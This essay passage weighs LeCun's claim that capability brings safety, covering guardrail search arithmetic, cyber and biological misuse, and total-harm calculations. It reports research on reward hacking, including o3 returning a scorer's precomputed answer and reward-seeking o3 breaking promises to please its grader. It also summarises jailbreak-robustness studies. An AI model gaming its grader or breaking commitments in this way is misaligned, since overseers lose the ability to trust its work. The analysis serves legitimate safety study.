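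VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes LeCun as saying that such systems can be given goals and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". If so, they would be easier to control than a chatbot that ignores its instructions, but they would also accomplish a badly written goal.

### Searching more plans

A simple calculation shows how search can undermine guardrails. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful but passes every guardrail, and that the system considers *N* independent plans. If *p* is the share of such plans, the chance of meeting at least one is

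1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Plans searched | Chance of meeting a harmful plan that passes | Miss rate needed to keep that chance at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 100 million |

If a system searches 10,000 times as many plans, its guardrails must miss harmful plans at one ten-thousandth of the previous rate to keep the risk the same. Better predictions lower the miss rate, while faster computers and better search methods increase the number of plans searched. Nothing in the design guarantees that the miss rate will fall as fast as the number of plans grows.

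A system that considers a harmful plan won't necessarily choose it, because it carries out only the plan with the lowest task cost. If harmful plans are no better at the task than harmless ones, the chance that the chosen plan is harmful stays at roughly 1 in 10,000, however long the search. If harmful plans always do better, the chance rises to 99.995% when the system considers 100,000 plans. Real tasks probably lie between these extremes. Harm often comes from shortcuts, such as driving too fast or skipping a check, which lower the task cost by saving time. But many other harmful plans fail at the task, such as one in which a robot sent to deliver coffee throws the cup at someone.

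Real planners usually take the best plans found so far and try variations on them, so the plans they consider aren't independent. This may reduce the risk, because 100,000 variations on a safe plan offer far fewer chances of harm than 100,000 unrelated plans. It may also increase the risk, because a planner that finds one plan exploiting a gap in the guardrails will then try many more like it.

LeCun has used almost the same arithmetic against LLMs. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. His slides give the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct as (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the chance that any one token goes wrong. This falls towards zero as answers get longer, and he concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign. His argument is also weak because it assumes independence, when an LLM can notice a mistake and correct it. LeCun could fairly make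 the same objection to calculations that treat plans as independent, but he can hardly deny that small error rates add up.

### Reward hacking

Experiments on reward hacking show whether systems find such gaps. Most involve training rather than planning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Like a planner, it searches for a high score.

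Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested in 2022 whether more capable agents exploit flaws in their rewards more. They gave agents slightly wrong rewards in several simulated tasks and varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger neural networks or longer training. In one task, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never completed its journey. More capable agents often earned a higher reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted, and the change was sometimes abrupt.

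In the same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far one can push an imperfect reward. Developers of chatbots often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated many answers, kept the one that a smaller model scored highest, and checked its score with the large model. The true score rose at first and then levelled off or fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising. For this method, they found that the true gain roughly followed

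*d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers are from the original chatbot's, *α* is the initial benefit and *β* reflects how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. The gain is largest at *d* = *α*/2*β* and falls to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation, which supports LeCun's view that better components help. Larger chatbots did not exploit the reward model more than small ones, so the pattern that Pan and colleagues found does not always hold.

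Recent LLMs do the same thing in more elaborate ways. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks. When it had to write a fast program, for example, it found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. On another set of tasks, where it could not see how METR would score it, o3 cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts.

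Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The difficulty is that a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

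1. They took versions of o3 from early and late in one training run, before any safety training.
2. They made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

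| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. By the end, whether the model did what it had said it would do depended largely on its estimate of the grader's preferences. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly favored the grader over users and developers, though how strongly varied by test. These versions had received no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released o3 behaves.

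The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce it.

Højmark and colleagues nevertheless expect it to grow in future models, because working out what the grader wants helps a model score well on many training tasks. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models more capable, and the same training could also encourage them to work for the grader. Researchers have mostly had to argue about such effects in words. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and this should make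 the arguments easier to test.

Newer models don't always cheat more. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said both were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks susceptible to them. This result shows that developers can make models more capable and more honest about their work at the same time, but because Anthropic had set out to reduce this behaviour, it doesn't show that greater capability made the models more honest.

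### The same problem in world models

LeCun can object that these experiments test a method he rejects. In his slides, he recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, except to adjust the system when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. A system with fixed objectives would have less opportunity to learn to please a grader. But its planner would still search for plans with a low predicted cost, and it could find ones that look good only because the world model is wrong.

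Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that this happens in already released world models, including two that LeCun co-authored. In one test, a simulated agent had to get through a door into another room. The planner generated 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the best predicted scores and generated 300 more that resembled them. It normally ran for 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 sequences. After each round, the researchers ran the current plan in the simulator to see whether it worked.

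| Rounds of search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling as the plans got worse. In one case the model predicted that the agent would reach its goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. By round 30 the planner no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved earlier.

This happens because some plans have a low predicted cost only because of an error in the model. A longer search finds more of these plans along with more good ones, and the planner can't tell them apart. The researchers couldn't either, using only the model's predictions. The predicted cost scored 0.51 at separating plans that worked from plans that failed, where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect.

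LeCun's best reply would be that a better world model removed most of the problem without any need to limit the search. The failures came from an error in the training data, where the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The model therefore learned to underestimate how far each action moved the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected data, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%, and the success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%.

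But the error did not show up in the usual measure of how well the model predicts. The researchers found it because they had run plans from every stage of the search, which is easy in a simulator but could be dangerous in a hospital.

The problem also varied widely across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost 8% or less. Letting the agent stop and plan again helped a lot. In the door task, it solved 88% of the problems by its second plan, although each search in that test stopped after 10 rounds, before the plans had deteriorated.

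LeCun co-authored a paper on this problem, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025). It studied a faster planner that adjusts its actions directly in whatever direction lowers the predicted cost. This planner heavily exploited errors in the world model. The slower planner that Tian and colleagues later tested seemed almost immune, but that comparison used a maze task, where Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems.

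Agrawal and colleagues tried two remedies. Retraining the model on the actual results of carrying out the planner's own plans did not improve the fast planner. Training the model on examples altered slightly to cause the largest errors let the fast planner match or beat the slower one in a tenth of the time. LeCun expects safety to improve this way, as engineers find weaknesses and fix them with changes that also make the system better.

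Both papers measured whether plans reached their goal, and neither tested guardrails. The failures would probably affect guardrails too, because a guardrail checks the same predicted states. If the model wrongly places the robot on the far side of a wall, a rule to keep away from people will check for people in the wrong room. Planning again is also less of a remedy for harm, because a robot can turn round after missing a door but can't undo knocking someone downstairs.

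### Rules that a program can check

Guardrails work best when engineers can write the rule exactly. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes tests in which ordinary software checked each action of an LLM agent against a fixed rule before allowing it. Without these checks, the agents broke such rules in 20% to 78% of their attempts, depending on the tasks and the model, and GPT-4o broke them more often than the newer GPT-5. The checks made these violations impossible by design, and the agents still completed at least as many tasks as before.

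This is good evidence for guardrails, and it shows that they needn't make a system less useful. It is weaker evidence for the turbojet claim, because the more capable model still broke rules until someone added the checks. The method also covers only what a program can verify. Software can compare a refund with the price of a ticket, but it can't as easily decide whether medical advice will hurt someone.

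Guardrails that rely on predictions give less consistent results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a world model's predictions more influence over an agent did not steadily make it safer. Blocking actions predicted to be dangerous provided useful protection in some cases, but the benefit varied with the model and the environment. Blocking sometimes reduced the number of tasks completed and took much more computing power.

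### Byrnes's criticism

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun's design leaves the hardest part unsolved, which is deciding what to put in the cost. LeCun's 2022 paper gives the system built-in drives, which might include hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as drives to be kind to people. Byrnes thinks drives like the first three would give the system reasons to protect itself and gain resources, much like Russell's coffee-fetching robot. The drives to be kind would have to outweigh these, but the paper describes the kindness drives in only a few phrases.

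Byrnes therefore tried to work out how engineers might build them. They could ask people to rate video clips by how well the humans in them seem to be doing, train a network to predict the ratings, and make its score a permanent part of the cost. He expected this to fail in two ways.

The network would have learned only from situations like those in the clips, so it might give a high score to people strapped to beds on a constant supply of heroin who keep thanking the robot. The robot might also discover that videos with certain strange textures score higher than videos of any real person. A system that searches for high scores will tend to find such errors, even ones too rare for random testing to catch.

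The second failure concerns the critic, a component of the design that learns to estimate future costs so that the system can plan without predicting everything in detail. Its estimates may be badly wrong for plans unlike anything that has happened before, and a system capable of inventing new technology would have many such plans to choose from.

Freezing the guardrail network creates another difficulty. If the guardrail reads the world model's internal representation of a person, and the world model keeps learning, that representation may change. The frozen guardrail would then no longer be checking the same thing.

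Byrnes acknowledged that the paper was so brief that he had to guess at LeCun's intentions. He considered the problem very hard but not hopeless, and described LeCun as better qualified than most people to work on it. He thought researchers should stop developing the design until they had solved the problem.

LeCun's answer to this kind of criticism, which he gave Fridman, is that engineers will correct faulty guardrails as the faults appear. A commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* understands his view as relying on safeguards that let people recover when an AI system behaves badly, without first having to specify all human values. That approach is reasonable for many machines, including cars, which were first sold before anyone had listed everything a car must not do.

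But engineers may not be able to correct faults fast enough to keep up with larger searches. In the illustrative example, suppose they find and block nine-tenths of the harmful plans that used to pass. The miss rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, yet a system that searches 100,000 plans still has about a 63% chance of finding a harmful one that passes. If the next version searches a million, the chance returns to 99.995%. To make lasting progress, engineers have to fix whole classes of faults, as Tian and colleagues did by correcting the training data, and the early failures have to be mild enough for people to learn from them.

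### What AMI Labs has built

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has plenty of money to work on the design, having raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, says that in September the company's vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, described it as in a "research and building phase" and not discussing product plans. Begeek's *World models* (2026) says even the partners and suppliers of such companies sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are working on. AMI Labs does have a partnership with Nabla, a healthcare company, to simulate the complexity of running medical services.

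Published research by LeCun and his colleagues shows that parts of the design work. Before he founded AMI Labs, his group at Meta trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. According to the abstract quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects, without training data from those laboratories. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun also co-authored, describes a world model that is quicker to train and plan with than earlier ones. The model can still plan only a short way ahead, and it needs recordings that cover enough of the situations it will face.

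LeCun has also continued to compare his approach with LLMs. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reported on a study from October in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero said a small, well-trained model formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size.

These projects deal mainly with perception, prediction and planning, and the guardrails are much less developed. AMI Labs' website describes systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails", but it doesn't specify what the guardrails would forbid or how they would detect a violation.

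## Misuse by people, and AI used for defence

The guardrails in LeCun's design are mostly meant to prevent accidents, though one of his examples, disobeying a human who wants to hurt others, is a rule against misuse. Misuse needs its own test because whatever makes a system more useful to honest people usually makes it more useful to criminals too. If a model gets better at finding flaws in software, everyone with access can use that ability. The risk of misuse falls only if the model refuses to help criminals or if the people they attack become better able to defend themselves.

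Better refusals may not be enough if the model's skill grows faster. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the harmful tasks that people ask for, and has the skill to complete a share *c* of the rest. The share it completes is

*c*(1 − *r*)

Suppose an older model refuses half of all harmful requests and has the skill to complete 10% of the rest, so it completes 5% overall. A newer model that refuses 90% but has the skill to complete 80% of the rest completes 8%, so it does more harm even though it refuses far more often. It would have to refuse about 94% of requests to match the older model.

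### LeCun's two arguments

LeCun's first argument is that good AI will keep bad AI in check. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that many groups will build intelligent systems and some will succeed in making them safe. If another system goes rogue, people can use the safe ones against it, which he described as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". Similarly, he said that bad people won't have better technology than good people. He expects AI assistants to screen out manipulation and to be at least as smart as the systems producing it.

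Fridman pointed out that it mattered a great deal who got nuclear weapons first. LeCun saw no parallel with AI, because he expects continuous progress, with each breakthrough spreading quickly. He recalled that others had reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months. He described history as a contest in which every advance meets a countermeasure.

His second argument is that AI that finds security flaws will make software more secure, because maintainers who find a flaw first can repair it before anyone exploits it.

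Both arguments are about the balance between attackers and defenders, so they can hold even if AI isn't harmless, but only if defenders get good AI in time and can act on its output. The rapid spread that LeCun describes makes it unlikely that one attacker will get far ahead, but it also gives criminals each new ability sooner.

Screening also works better against some harms than others. An AI assistant can read a suspicious message before its user does, and if it misses one in a hundred, the user can still ignore that one. It can't stop its user from breathing in an airborne virus, or protect a hospital's computers if the hospital hasn't installed the latest security updates.

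LeCun disagrees that AI systems should be kept locked away because terrorists might use them. He told Fridman that a few companies controlling everybody's information through proprietary AI is a much bigger danger than everything else. That is a serious argument for open models, but it concerns a different danger and doesn't show that open models are hard to misuse.

### Do more capable models refuse better?

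*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether larger language models are harder to fool. The researchers attacked several families of models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool.

They then tried adversarial training, further training a model on examples of attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist the attacks equally well, but they needed more computing power overall because each example took more of it.

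The researchers also compared how fast attack and defence improve with more computing power. If the defender uses *k* times as much computing power for adversarial training, the attacker needs about *k*ˢ times as much to keep the same success rate. The two sides are level if *s* is 1, but it was below 1 for models of every size, so attackers had the advantage. If *s* were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much would only force the attacker to use twice as much.

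The trend gives LeCun some hope, because larger models with adversarial training might eventually give defenders the advantage. But that advantage would come from size and safety training together. The models were also much smaller than today's chatbots, and classifying spam is simpler than deciding which requests to refuse. Ren and colleagues studied chatbots and found that more capable ones were somewhat worse at resisting human-written jailbreaks.

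Newer models can still be much better protected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

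That comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of safeguards, because both changed between the two models. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic separated them in 2025 by testing one model with and without classifiers, which are separate safeguard programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. On a large set of artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also added about 24% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. The model itself was no more capable than before, so the whole gain came from the classifiers.

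Developers report refusal rates in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. In Anthropic's system cards from late 2025, its models responded harmlessly to over 99% of plainly harmful requests, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as larger models. Refusing an obviously harmful request evidently takes little capability. Disguised requests are harder, as are those that are harmful only if the user intends to misuse the answer.

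Many cybersecurity requests are of the second kind. A company that wants to repair its website and a thief who wants to break into it may both ask a model to look for flaws in the same code. A smarter model may notice a clumsy lie, but it can't tell the two apart if their requests are identical. Anthropic therefore runs a programme that checks the identities of security professionals and then lifts some safeguards for them. This is a sensible precaution, but it is separate from making the model better.

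### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Anthropic's tests suggested that this was its best aligned model so far, but the model was also extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

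Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair that software before criminals got similar models. In June it added about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says that no one, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

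A developer has a commercial interest in making its product sound powerful, but outside tests supported Anthropic's claims. AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thinks such abilities increasingly arise as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. This is a problem for the turbojet claim, because developers who were trying to make AI better in general also made it more useful to attackers.

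Mythos Preview is also useful for defence. In the first month, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

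### Found, but not yet fixed

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and by 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws. Maintainers had fixed 75 of them, or 14%.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, and the security industry usually allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing the fixes. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

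By November the list was far longer. Most of the following figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and are as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by the model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
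| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

At the end of the month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a higher figure of 629 flaws confirmed as patched. Most of the difference probably comes from how Anthropic counts, because the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September. Maintainers have therefore fixed about 4% of disclosed flaws on one count and 12% on the other.

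Even by the higher count, maintainers have made roughly 80 fixes a month since April. At that rate, fixing the rest would take more than four years, even with no new reports. This estimate is rough because many of the reports are recent and maintainers may get faster.

The security company VulnCheck was unimpressed by the flaws themselves. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers were known to have used only two. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's list and reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

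Some of this criticism is unfair. VulnCheck compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, but maintainers can hardly fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. If attackers have used only two of the flaws, that is also good news, since the project is meant to fix flaws before attackers use them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. When partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair their own products, the repairs don't appear in the ledger.

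Organisations that repair their own software seem to be much faster. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for them in the spring. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code. So the repair rate depends at least as much on who is responsible for the software as on how capable the AI is.

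### Zero Energy

AISI responded to models like Mythos Preview by building harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI deliberately left a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one.

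AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken in anyway, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
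| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut it out. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-run company.

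It is still strong evidence about what the models can do. AISI said it supported OpenAI's view that both models reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. While preparing to release the first Astra model, it increased its testing of safeguards to match.

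Switching off the safeguards also made clear that they are separate from the model's skill. GPT-6.2 Astra is as capable without them as with them, and only the version with them is fit for the public. An airline can't buy a jet engine and then remove the part that makes it safe while keeping its full performance, at least not as easily. (A thinner casing would come closest.)

### Who gains first?

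Attackers have one advantage whichever model they use. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that an attack has a clear measure of success, because it either works or doesn't. Automated tools do well when they have such a measure. Defenders rarely have one, and they work on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

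Defenders' main advantage is that they can get the best models first. The companies that make these models can choose their customers, monitor use and withdraw access, and governments can press them to do so. None of this works once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, now called open-weight, run it privately and remove its safeguards.

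Defenders' head start is thus roughly the time that open-weight models take to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on that test.

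If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, the range would be March to June 2027. AISI warned that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps of April 2026, so the real lag could be longer.

A few months would be enough if each flaw took two weeks to repair and everyone installed the repair at once. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by November were still unfixed, and many users install updates late or never. Attackers are also improving quickly. AISI tracks the length of the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since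 exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

For several months after the release of Mythos Preview, the evidence supported LeCun's view. Software makers issued patches at record rates, and by late September attacks had not risen comparably. In October, Linux's developers patched more than a thousand flaws in the core of the operating system, which runs most of the internet's servers. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in early November that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws found.

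Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining cheap open models with software that security professionals had written to test their own defences. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that these attacks are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now.

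These reports are compatible because none of the weaknesses used in the attacks were new, according to the NCSC. It said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. AI made it quicker and cheaper to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. So far, criminals seem to have gained mainly from cheap models of moderate ability, while the most capable models have mostly helped defenders. That is a better outcome than many people feared in April, but it is due in large part to the decision not to release Mythos Preview widely.

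Institutions are now trying to speed up repairs. EconoTimes reports that, from January 2027, Anthropic plans to allow only 30 days before disclosing serious flaws. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### Biology

A software company can send a fix to a billion devices overnight, but no one can protect a billion people from a new virus that quickly. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first well-tested vaccines that December. That was very fast for a vaccine, yet most of the world waited months longer for doses. AI may help researchers design a vaccine sooner, but they still have to test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it.

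Attackers also face physical obstacles. Laboratory work takes practical skill, so a good written answer may not be enough to make an experiment succeed. Two controlled studies from February 2026 measured how much LLMs help novices and got very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in a real laboratory. The researchers trained 153 novices in safety and in using LLMs, then randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' biological safety classifiers were off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of a virus laboratory.

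The LLMs made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). But the LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a substantial help.

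*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background answered questions, and 47 with a technical background did longer tasks that involved programming. Participants with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison. The LLMs alone often did better than novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

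The two results are consistent if LLMs are much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching hands-on skills. The laboratory trial is more reassuring, and it is closer to what a real attacker would have to do. But it tested models from mid-2025, and so few people in either group finished the series that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Neither study tested experts with bad intentions, who already have the practical skills.

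LeCun's two arguments are weaker for biological attacks. An AI police force can't recall a virus once it is spreading, and finding a weakness in the human immune system doesn't provide a way to fix it. Society has to rely more on prevention, such as AI systems that effectively refuse dangerous requests and companies that check orders for synthetic DNA.

### When greater capability lowers the risk

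Whether a more capable model helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on whether defenders can repair the flaws they find with it before attackers get a similar model. A repair is complete when everyone the flaw could harm is protected.

A browser maker can usually meet this condition because it controls its code, has paid staff and can update most of its users automatically. A volunteer who maintains a small software library in the evenings may not meet it, and a hospital with a scanner it can't switch off for updates may not either. A model that finds twice as many flaws may only give these defenders a longer list. They would benefit more from a model that writes and tests good patches, provided somebody installs them.

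Head starts would matter less if developers used AI to find flaws before releasing software, since users would then have nothing to patch. Anthropic expects this practice to make software far more secure in the long run, and it is probably the best argument for LeCun's view. But the practice works only if developers check their code with models about as good as the attackers' models, and it does little for the old software that will remain in use for decades.

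A head start of a few months helps little against harms that nobody can repair quickly. For such harms, a more capable model lowers the risk only if its refusals improve faster than its skill and nobody can remove them. Closed models might meet both conditions with strong enough safeguards. Open-weight models currently fail the second, so it matters more whether they contain the dangerous knowledge at all. Developers can try to leave that knowledge out of the training data, deliberately making the model less capable in that field.

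## Fewer failures, larger consequences

Even if nobody misuses it, an AI system that has fewer accidents per task can cause more harm in total if people use it far more often or trust it with tasks where a failure does more damage. LeCun's comparison with jet engines is about the risk each time the machine runs, which is what matters most to an airline passenger. A government also has to consider the total harm.

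### Risk per use and total harm

The expected harm from a system in a year is

*N* × *p* × *H*

where *N* is the number of times people use it, *p* is the chance of a serious failure each time and *H* is the average harm when it fails. Better engineering usually lowers *p*. It also tends to raise *N*, because people use good tools more, and *H*, because they use them for more important work.

Suppose an AI system approves small refunds, and its successor is reliable enough to approve business contracts. The numbers are invented.

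| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Chance of serious failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious failures per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm per failure | $100 | $10,000 |
| Total harm per year | $100,000 | $10 million |

The newer system is a hundred times more reliable, but it does a hundred times more harm. To keep total harm at $100,000, its failure rate would have to fall to 1 in 10 million.

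The newer system's larger total harm doesn't make it bad. The expected harm per use is 10 cents in both cases, and 100 million uses presumably bring far more benefit than 1 million. If human clerks would have lost $50 million on the same contracts, the newer system has prevented $40 million of harm.

Total harm matters more when the people harmed get none of the benefit, or when nobody can make up for the loss. A company can pay $10 million in compensation out of its profits, but it can't compensate people it has killed. The timing of failures also matters. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so a thousand failures might all happen the day after a faulty update instead of being spread over a year.

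### How airlines outpaced their own growth

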